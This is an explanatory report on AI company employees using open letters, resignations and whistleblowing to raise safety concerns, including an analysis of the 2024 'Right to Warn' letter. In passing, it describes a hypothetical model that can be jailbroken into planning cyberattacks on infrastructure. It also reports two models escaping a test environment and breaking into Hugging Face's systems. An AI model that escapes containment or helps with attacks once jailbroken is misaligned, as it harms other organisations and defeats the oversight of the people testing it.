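# Employee open letters as a way to raise AI safety concerns after internal escalation fails

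## What is an employee open letter, and what would count as success?

An employee open letter is a public statement by current or former staff about their organisation or industry, signed by name or anonymously. AI workers have used the form since at least 2018, when 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense (*Activism by the AI Community*, 2020). Later letters have dealt with military uses of AI, contracts that stop staff from criticising their employer, and the speed of AI development.

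*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that illustrates how someone might come to write an open letter. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals' latest products. A routine internal test finds that, with a bit of jailbreaking (wording requests to get around a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under intense pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it publicly misreports the test results. If one of the testers had already objected to her manager and nothing had happened, she would have to decide where else to take her concern.

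### The routes

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible audiences for an employee's concern into her employer, government bodies, and everyone else, which often means the press. Listed individually, these give her about eleven routes.

| Route | Who hears the concern | Does it become public? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | One person, who may have made the decision in dispute | No |
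| Safety team | Colleagues who understand the problem but may lack the power to stop a release | No |
| Hotline | Whoever the company has put in charge of it | No |
| Executives | The people who answer for the release | No |
| Board | Directors, who can overrule or replace the executives | Rarely |
| Regulator | Officials with legal powers over some part of the company's conduct | Not at first, though an investigation may bring it out |
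| Legislature | Lawmakers and their staff | Yes at an open hearing, no in a private meeting |
| Court | A judge and the employer's lawyers | Usually, though courts can seal documents |
| Press | A journalist, then the journalist's readers | Yes, sometimes without the source's name |
| Open letter | Colleagues, executives, officials and the public, all at once | Yes |
| Resignation | The manager and close colleagues | Only if the person leaving explains why |

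Internal escalation means raising a concern through any of the routes from manager to board. Whistleblowing is a broader term that means an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company.

People do seem to start with the internal channels at the top of the table. AIWI (the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies) looked at six named whistleblowers from AI and big technology companies, and all six had tried internal channels before going outside. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the same pattern, based on a journalist's long experience with sources. Those sources raise the matter informally, usually more than once, and almost all then try an official channel before approaching the media or legislators.

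In practice the routes overlap. A hotline can send a concern to people with a stake in the answer. Transformer reported that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through the legal team that would also have to respond on the company's behalf. People also combine routes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and posted warnings on social media that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within a month, the speaker of the New York City Council had asked him to testify at a hearing on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) covers David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and combined his resignation with an essay in The Atlantic.

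Some employees also don't know what options they have. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey response from an AI worker who had never heard of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

### Kinds of letter

A letter's addressee determines who could grant its request. Many employee letters go to the employer. More than 1,000 Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive, Andy Jassy, about the damage they expected from the company's AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff asked the leaders of both companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*).

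Other letters go to a government. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by employees of several AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. A government could bind every company, not just one, but would probably take years, whereas an employer can reverse its own decision overnight.

A few open letters are addressed to the public at large, but in a sense all of them are meant for the public, since the signatories could have sent a private memo. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three of the company's oversight bodies in October 2026, and then posted it online.

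Letters also differ in whether they name their signatories. In the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, AI workers asked companies to let staff voice safety concerns. Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names, but all four who worked at OpenAI at the time signed anonymously. The Amazon signatories were also anonymous. Anonymity protects signers, but readers can't judge an anonymous signer's expertise, or even be sure that the person works at the company, unless they trust whoever checked the signatures.

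Management's attitude also matters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signatory list from the day the letter appeared names 867 of the 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The executives' support may explain why so many gave their names, since signing alongside your boss carries little risk. For the same reason, a letter that executives have signed is weak evidence that anyone's internal complaint had failed.

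OpenAI publicly opposed the three fired researchers, saying they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Its response to the 2024 letter had been milder. In Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, a spokesperson agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and the company pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board-led safety committee.

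People often group employee letters with two other things. One is the petition by outside experts. The best-known is probably the March 2023 letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised to demand a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that developers carried on regardless. Outside experts may be more eminent than any employee, but they can't claim to have seen the test results, and they have no labour to withhold. Employees have both knowledge and some leverage, meaning something they can withhold or damage if the company ignores them. Some cases are mixed. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, described a letter to California's attorney general from more than 30 experts, nine of whom had worked at OpenAI.

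The other is the leak, such as Frances Haugen's release of internal Facebook documents. In August 2025 journalists published the contents of a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage minors in romantic conversation, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about it, according to AIWI. Nobody needed to sign anything, because the document was the evidence. An open letter tends to have many signatures but few or no documents.

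### Unsafe but lawful

Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the tester's company has broken the law if no disaster has happened. After a disaster, they think an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction, since some US criminal laws are very broad.

AI safety concerns differ from ordinary whistleblowing because there may be no broken law to report. A bank clerk who finds forged accounts can name the law that was broken and report it to the agency that handles such complaints. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) treats government whistleblower programmes as a way of uncovering noncompliance, and such programmes can do little where no rules apply. Wilson and colleagues wrote that in 2025 no US law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. Forty-four states protected workers from being fired for disclosures in the public interest,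 but courts had wanted workers to identify a particular statute that their employer had violated.

OpenAI employees tried to get around this in July 2024 by filing a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees argued that a company that breaks its public safety commitments misleads its investors and so commits securities fraud. The argument is ingenious, but it would leave employees with nothing to report if their company had never promised any safety measures.

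California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, a 2025 law that protects some reports of catastrophic risk. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives SB 53's threshold as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

Even under a law of this kind, the employee would be reporting a harm that hasn't happened. Existing statutes that cover danger tend to require that it be "substantial and specific". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that this is hard to prove when nobody can predict what form an AI risk will take or when it will arrive, and when experts disagree about its size. For this reason, Bullock and Arnold expected the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 federal bill, not to cover concerns about highly speculative future harm. One proposed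 fix is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would protect many more people, presumably including more who turn out to be wrong.

The evidence is usually confidential, too. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and safety work of no competitive value. The tester's finding that the safeguards fail looks like ordinary confidential information, not a trade secret. But her contract may well forbid her to publish either, and US law lets her give trade secrets in confidence to government officials or a lawyer, but not to a newspaper. So if she and her colleagues write an open letter, they can state their conclusion but not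 show how they reached it, and readers have to judge how far to believe it by who signed.

### Four tests of success

People who call a letter a success, or a failure, may have quite different results in mind. There are four worth keeping apart:

1. New information reached outsiders. People outside the company learned of a concern, or of the facts behind it, that they had not known about. This is surfacing.
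2. The disputed decision changed. The company dropped the contract, delayed the release, or did whatever else the signatories had asked for.
3. The rules on employee speech changed. Staff can now raise concerns that a contract or a company policy used to keep them from raising.
4. Law or the public agenda changed. Legislators passed something, or at least began to argue about a subject they had been ignoring.

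A letter can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. Google's part in Project Maven became known in March 2018, a month before the employees' letter, so the letter revealed how many staff objected but not the contract itself. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The 2023 pause letter drew wide attention but did not bring about a pause. "Pacing the Frontier" did not dispute a company decision, so the second test does not apply to it.

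The tests also need a fixed standard, and the obvious one is what the signatories asked for. AIWI found "some form of company-level change" in all six of its named cases. In one, Shane Jones warned US regulators and senators that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the product off the market. Whether that change was a success depends on what Jones wanted. The six cases are also a selected group, since AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which sixteen were anonymous.

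For the tester with the cyberattack results, only the second test directly concerns the model she is worried about. A letter that passes the others may help whoever finds the next problem.

### The counterfactual problem

Even when a company makes the kind of change a letter requested, the letter may not have caused it. Suppose a company allows two weeks for safety testing before each release. On 1 March, 200 employees publish a letter demanding six. On 20 March the company announces that it will allow five, and newspapers credit the letter. But a board committee had been reviewing the testing period since January, and its draft, which none of the signatories had seen, already recommended five weeks.

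The letter may have had no effect, or it may have brought forward by months a decision that would otherwise have waited until summer. It may also have kept the executives from cutting five weeks to three. The announcement would read the same in each case. Dated drafts or candid testimony from the people who decided could distinguish these cases, but companies seldom publish either. Comparison with rival companies offers weaker evidence. If they lengthened their testing that spring without a letter, the letter probably mattered less.

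Sometimes a single event causes both the letter and the change that follows it. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If a government now tightens its rules, it will be hard to tell whether it is responding to the letter's 1,000 signatures or to the break-in.

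Observers can also wrongly conclude that a letter failed. It may have made executives more careful about the next decision, which nobody outside the company would see. The people involved also have a stake in how the letter is judged. Signatories would like to think the risk they took was worthwhile, while the company has a strong reason to deny that public pressure works, since admitting it would invite more.

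Sympathetic observers also sometimes claim more influence than they can show. AIWI credits Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise the company, with influencing several pieces of legislation, including SB 53. Further down the same page, it concedes that the direct link between his case and any policy is unknown, which is the safer statement.

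## Why do employees go public, and how could a letter work?

The tester who found that her company's safeguards fail can keep complaining, resign, or stay quiet. The classic account of this choice is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a 1970 book about how people respond when a business, state or other organisation starts to decline. He called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice".

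### Exit, voice and silence

When people leave an organisation that needs them, they hurt it, but its managers may never learn why they left. Complaining tells managers the reason, but it takes time and effort and is sometimes dangerous. Hirschman expected people to complain when leaving is hard, or when they think a complaint has a fair chance of working. When leaving is easy, they tend to leave, and the people who cared most often go first. Washington Monthly gives the example of private schools, whose growth took away the parents who would otherwise have pushed hardest to reform public schools.

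Some managers are glad to see their critics leave. Hirschman thought that a firm with little competition might even offer a way out to "those whose voice might be uncomfortable". Attachment to the organisation, which he called loyalty, makes members put off leaving, and in the meantime their complaints have a chance to work.

People stay silent when they would lose too much by leaving and complaining looks pointless or risky. Loyalty can also keep them silent. Hirschman wondered why unhappy senior officials had not resigned over the Vietnam War.

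The theory doesn't clearly predict what employees of a frontier AI company will do. A good researcher can leave easily because she can find another job within days, but she may have a fortune in shares that she can't yet sell, and she may believe that her employer, though flawed, is more careful than its competitors. A customer who switches brands escapes the bad product, but a researcher who resigns over a danger to everyone is still in danger, so she has a reason to keep complaining after she leaves.

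Exit can also make voice stronger. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* assumes that an organisation's leaders can prevent a costly departure by changing their policy. Voice then gives members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. Suppose that ten researchers will quit unless their company delays a release by at least two weeks. Replacing them would cost $50 million, and each week of delay costs $5 million. If the researchers have no say, the executives will delay by two weeks, which costs $10 million and is $40 million cheaper than replacing them. If the researchers can bargain, they might get a delay of up to ten weeks, which would cost the company as much as replacing them. Bargaining is worthwhile for the researchers if the extra weeks matter more to them than the time and risk involved.

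In a later article that reused the book's title, Hirschman admitted that he had biased his argument against voice by treating it as a burden and exit as generally free of one. The protests in 1970, after the US invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, reminded him that people sometimes find protest rewarding in itself. If that is true of AI staff, some will sign a letter that they don't expect to succeed.

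### What surveys of staff have found

Many people who build AI seem to keep quiet about their concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency. Of those surveyed, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. The reasons given included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%).

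Mousicos presents the 82% as silence about safety, but the wording is broad enough to include someone who said nothing about an inflated accuracy score. "AI workers" could also include staff at almost any software company. Most people with a few years' experience have kept quiet about something in a meeting, so the 54% is probably the more informative figure.

The survey covered meetings, and the best evidence on hotlines and other formal channels comes from interviews. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on conversations with current and former insiders at frontier AI companies. Many of them did not know, understand or trust the internal reporting system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".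 People who agree to talk to campaigners may be more suspicious than their colleagues, but the second answer is quite specific and describes a penalty that would be very hard to prove.

Even an open dismissal can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her objections played no part in the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that everyone still at the company is watching. Whatever the real reason for the dismissal, a cautious colleague might well decide to say less.

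A better survey may be coming. AIWI, working with Coventry University, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know of. To screen out impostors, the survey includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the respondents will be volunteers, so the results may reflect people who already have a concern more than the average employee.

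Staff may also give a channel a better score than they think it deserves. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) examined 44 sessions at a management consulting firm in which employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the sessions, depending on how high a rating counts as favourable, the employee rated a theme favourably and then raised a serious concern about it. If AI staff behave similarly, a company could report that most of them trust its hotline while many privately don't.

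### A resignation compared with a letter

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years first, so their shares had presumably vested. As Fortune noted, sceptics commonly suspect AI companies of talking up the dangers to make their products seem all-powerful. Because Coxon had given up his unvested equity, he could answer that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

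Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular breach. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His case is therefore a poor example of someone going public because a specific internal complaint had failed, and there was no disputed decision for Anthropic to reverse.

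The resignation drew far more views than most open letters are likely to get. One person can also write exactly what he thinks, while several hundred people have to agree on a text and will tend to settle on something mild. The cautious request in "Pacing the Frontier" is much milder than Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives".

An employee can resign only once. After that, they have no labour to withhold, can't see new test results and can't take part in the next argument about a release. Companies can also explain away a single departure. Anthropic could easily say that someone who had spent four months there barely knew the place, but it would be much harder to say that of 300 signatories from every team. If all goes well, signatories keep their jobs and their access, but their managers still decide their pay and promotion.

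Coxon's exit seems to have encouraged the critics inside Anthropic, although under Hirschman's theory losing one of them should have weakened the rest. Two current employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The result was a bit like an open letter written by a departing employee and signed by two current ones. They might have spoken up anyway, but a colleague's resignation gave them an obvious occasion.

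### Five ways a letter could work

Executives might give way to a letter because they fear the signatories will leave. This requires that the signatories are hard to replace and that executives believe they would go. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers so scarce that a few have had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep people like that. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

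An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that the company's policy positions come from what the company sees in its own technology and how quickly it is advancing. Other sources said executives were already adapting to a political backlash against AI.

If staff do have this influence, only a small group of them has it. Twenty signatures from the team that trains a company's models are probably a bigger threat than a thousand from people the company could replace within months. High pay also makes the threat harder to carry out, because someone with millions in unvested shares would lose a lot by quitting. And if AI systems take over more of the research, even this small group will become easier to replace.

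A letter may also damage the company's reputation among people whose opinion it needs, such as customers, investors or the graduates it hopes to hire. This works better if the company looks worse than its rivals, since a customer who believes that every AI company is reckless has no better one to switch to. Anthropic is more exposed than most because it has long presented itself as the responsible one. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, so investors' opinions mattered more than usual. However, warnings of catastrophe may not do much damage. If sceptics are right that these warnings make the products seem powerful, some investors will find them encouraging.

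The third way a letter could work is by revealing new information. The signatories must know something that outsiders don't, be able to disclose it, and persuade readers that it is true. AI companies do have things to disclose. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece co-written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, recounts how OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch founded AIWI and has an interest in the argument, but the sequence of events supports it. Presumably some OpenAI employees knew about these incidents before the public did.

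Confidentiality is the usual obstacle to going public. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they can say. But employees' opinions can also be news, because many people don't know that some researchers who build AI think it could kill everyone.

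The fourth mechanism is that a letter can show staff how many of their colleagues share their concerns. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 researchers think its safety testing is inadequate, but each believes that only a handful of others agree. Nobody speaks up in meetings, so everyone seems content. Movchan's figures suggest that something like this happens. Of the AI workers in the survey, 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities, yet most had kept a concern to themselves in a meeting. Each researcher could learn from a private poll that 60 people agree. With a public list, each also knows that the other 59 have seen it, and that they know she has seen it. This is called common knowledge, and it makes joint action less frightening because nobody has to wonder whether the others know.

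A letter only works this way if staff have been underestimating how many of them agree. If only six of the 100 are worried, a letter with six names will make that common knowledge too. Names also work better than anonymous entries, because staff can't approach a colleague they can't identify. "We Will Not Be Divided", the letter from Google and OpenAI staff about the Pentagon's demands, extended the idea to two rival companies by letting each group see that the other had committed itself.

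Finally, a letter can give cover to someone in power who already wants to do what the signatories ask. A research director who favours a longer testing period may not want to be the only executive holding up a release. With a letter from 200 staff, she can present the delay as a way to keep the team together. This works only if such a person exists, has the authority to act, and is asked for something she can grant.

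Legislators can use the same cover. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders already wanted AI regulation, so Coxon probably gave him a better argument for it without changing his mind. But such cover can annoy other politicians. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, and policymakers were frustrated that AI companies sometimes opposed proposals and sometimes supported them.

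### Who signs first

All five mechanisms require people to sign, and few people want to be the first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), analyzes such situations by giving each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs. Granovetter's main example was a riot, in which the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A letter is similar, since a company can fire one signatory much more easily than 500.

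In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, each person will sign a letter once a certain number of colleagues have signed. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 signs first. The person with threshold 1 then sees one name and signs, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person signs as before, but everyone else is waiting for at least two names. The letter ends with one signature. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, and an opinion poll would show no difference between the two firms.

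Both outcomes depend on F(n), the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. A letter with n signatures in one round will have F(n) in the next, and it stops growing when F(n) = n. In the original firm, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2 and F(2) is 3, and the count keeps rising until it reaches 100. In the altered firm, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so the letter stops at one signature.

Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A journalist would probably describe the original firm as a company in revolt and the altered one as a company with a single malcontent. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, describe a group that is keen to act but does nothing because nobody will go first. Another group, with much weaker average interest, mobilises completely. If few employees sign a letter, the rest may disagree with it, or they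 may all be waiting for each other.

Organisers can get round the gap by collecting names privately. Suppose they promise to publish nothing until all 100 people in the altered firm have pledged. Each person then knows that her name will appear beside 99 others or not at all. Nobody's threshold is higher than 99, so all 100 can sign.

A target of 100 is far higher than this firm needs, and it lets any one employee block the letter. With a target of three, the person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2 could all pledge safely, since each would appear with two others. Once their names were public, the person with threshold 3 would sign, then the person with threshold 4, and so on until all 100 employees had signed. The organisers only need a target high enough to get past the gap in thresholds, but they don't know where that gap is. If they set the target too low, the letter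 may come out and then stall publicly, while too high a target may mean it never comes out.

This is a reason to recruit the first names quietly, to begin with people who have little to lose, and to publish with a long list. Granovetter's strike example helps to identify those people, because he expected teachers with tenure to have lower thresholds than teachers without it. At an AI company, the equivalent of tenure might be vested shares, a scarce skill or a secure right to live in the country. The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" presumably gathered most of their names before publication, given how many the statement carried on its first day. Collecting names privately is also risky, because until publication everyone on the list depends on the discretion of whoever keeps it.

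Granovetter's model is too simple in several ways. In the basic version everyone has the same influence, but a junior engineer who would ignore 40 strangers might sign as soon as her team leader does. Thresholds also stay fixed, and nobody who has joined can drop out. A real company can act while people are still signing. Firing someone could frighten some people into withdrawing or anger others into signing, and conceding half of what the letter asks might satisfy the moderates. Some people may even be less willing to sign a longer list. If 900 colleagues have signed, one more name adds little, and an employee may prefer to leave the risk to them. The wording also matters, since a milder letter lowers many people's thresholds at once. Even a perfect model of who signs would not predict whether the company will listen.

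### Is a signature cheap talk?

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Sceptics can make this complaint about open letters, because signing takes a minute and may impress one's friends, and people sign for all sorts of reasons. On this view, a signature is informative only if the signer stands to lose something by signing or would be expected to disagree with the letter.

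A signature is stronger evidence when signing is risky, as some invented numbers show. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is unsafe to release, then learns that an engineer has signed a letter against the release. If signing carries no risk and is fashionable, she might have a 90% chance of signing when the model is unsafe and an 80% chance when it is safe. The reader should then move from 30% to about 33%, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If signing could end her career, the chances might be 30% when the model is unsafe and 3% when it is safe, and the reader should move to about 81%. Readers should also pay attention if a product manager whose bonus depends on the release signs, because he would hardly ever do so unless something was badly wrong.

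The usual reply is that the number and seniority of signers are informative too, and many weak signals can add up to a strong one. If signing carries no risk and is fashionable, and all 20 engineers asked sign, the reader should be about 82% confident, slightly more than for the one engineer who risked her career.

The calculation assumes that the 20 decided independently. Employees in Granovetter's firm did not. The person with threshold 60 signed because 60 others had, so her name adds very little to theirs. The number of people who declined also matters. If ten of the 20 had refused, the same assumptions would push the reader's estimate to well below 1%, since engineers who sign so readily must have had a reason to refuse. Readers of an open letter see only the names of those who agreed. They should worry much more about 200 signatures from a safety department of 250 than about 200 from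 a company of 100,000.

Seniority also helps, because a senior researcher is more likely to have seen the evidence and often has more to lose. Hubinger, who is in charge of alignment science at Anthropic, admitted in a reply to Coxon that there is no plan yet. Someone in that job has every professional reason to say that the work is going well, so the admission deserves more weight than it would from a stranger. However, Hubinger may have risked little by making it, since Curi describes AI companies' social media policies as largely freewheeling for top researchers.

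A signature that requires personal sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Coxon's decision to give up his shares made it hard to believe that he was advertising Anthropic, but it didn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Readers need his reasons to judge that, or evidence that someone else can check. The tester's results, for example, would be just as alarming if she had nothing to lose by publishing them.

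## What did the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter achieve?

Thirteen current and former AI workers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, asking AI companies to change their rules on what staff may say. The requests are specific enough that anyone can check which ones the companies have granted. The letter's own effect is harder to determine because eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI, which had dropped its most notorious restriction twelve days before they published it.

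### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the spring of 2024, several employees who worked on safety left OpenAI. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had joined hoping that the company would invest more in safety research as its systems grew more capable, and he left because it hadn't. In May, Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever resigned. They had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that the company disbanded the team within days of their departure, a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

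Most people who left OpenAI said much less than that. On 17 May, Vox published a likely reason in a report on the papers OpenAI gave departing staff. The programmer Simon Willison reposted the key passage.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became their own, over time. When employees left, the company sent them a general release and told them to sign it within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. By signing, they promised never to criticise OpenAI or tell anyone about that promise. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke either promise, they could lose all their vested equity. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

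One former employee found a lawyer and refused. OpenAI then warned him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional events where staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would keep his units but might never be able to sell them.

Most people signed, according to Vox. Someone with no plans to criticise OpenAI had nothing to lose that week by signing, but might lose millions by refusing. Because contented and worried people had signed the same promise, outsiders could learn nothing from a former employee's silence. The secrecy clause made this worse, because outsiders didn't know about the promise and so couldn't take it into account. In a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that people who had signed such secret agreements should not hold positions in which others might take their silence for approval.

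Kokotajlo refused to sign. In the same discussion, he said he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which left them with the other 15%. "I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," he explained, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He still couldn't say everything, because he had to honour the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

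OpenAI took six days to back down. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, denied having known about the threat to vested equity, and said his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that, Gizmodo reported, showed Altman and other executives had signed off on the terms. The same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), several executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting. On 23 May the company told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and never would. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed that it had released most former employees from the clause. The exception was mutual agreements, in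 which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

On those terms, Kokotajlo would keep his equity after all. The dispute over what Altman knew continued. In April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, said in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices and his part in them, according to Fortune (2025).

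If Altman's account is right, OpenAI would have changed the contracts even without the Vox story, though perhaps more slowly and without releasing people who had already signed. On either account, the open letter came too late to have caused the change. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his contract may have contributed, since the Vox story mentioned it.

OpenAI's confidentiality agreements remained in force, and the company had not promised to let its critics take part in future share sales, as Saunders complained at the time.

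### The argument and the four principles

The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories did not trust special corporate structures, such as OpenAI's non-profit board, to make up for this. They argued that until governments supervise the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the company that may be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks come from conduct that is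 legal.

They therefore called on companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
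4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the last of these, staff should be free to go straight to the public until their company has an adequate anonymous process. The signatories accept that once such a process exists, staff should use it first. This gives companies a reason to create a good process, because a good one would keep most disputes private. But the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate, and a company and its critics would probably disagree.

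Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, explained what each principle would allow. The ban on gag agreements covers opinions and public information. A company would break it, in spirit at least, by firing someone for a research paper that criticised the AI industry using only published facts. The anonymous process covers confidential information. Each concern would go to every board member, the relevant regulator and an outside technical expert at the same time, so that none of them could suppress it. A phone line to a single director who can identify the caller would not qualify. The outside expert would keep the details secret but could announce that it had received several worrying reports about a company.

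To illustrate the last principle, Saunders imagined an employee, Eve, whose company promises to answer concerns within 30 days. If Eve reports a problem and hears nothing in that time, she may talk to a reporter, while revealing as little confidential information as she can. The principle does not protect her if she ignores the company's reporting channel and posts an angry thread full of trade secrets.

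Two of the principles overlap awkwardly. On a plain reading, the principle on open criticism already lets staff discuss non-technical secrets in public at any time, but under the principle on retaliation they should try the internal process first. Saunders reconciled the two by applying the first to information without competitive value and the second, which allows publication after the internal process fails, to everything else. He conceded that the principles were "not fully precise" and that any company adopting them would have to work out the details.

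### Who signed

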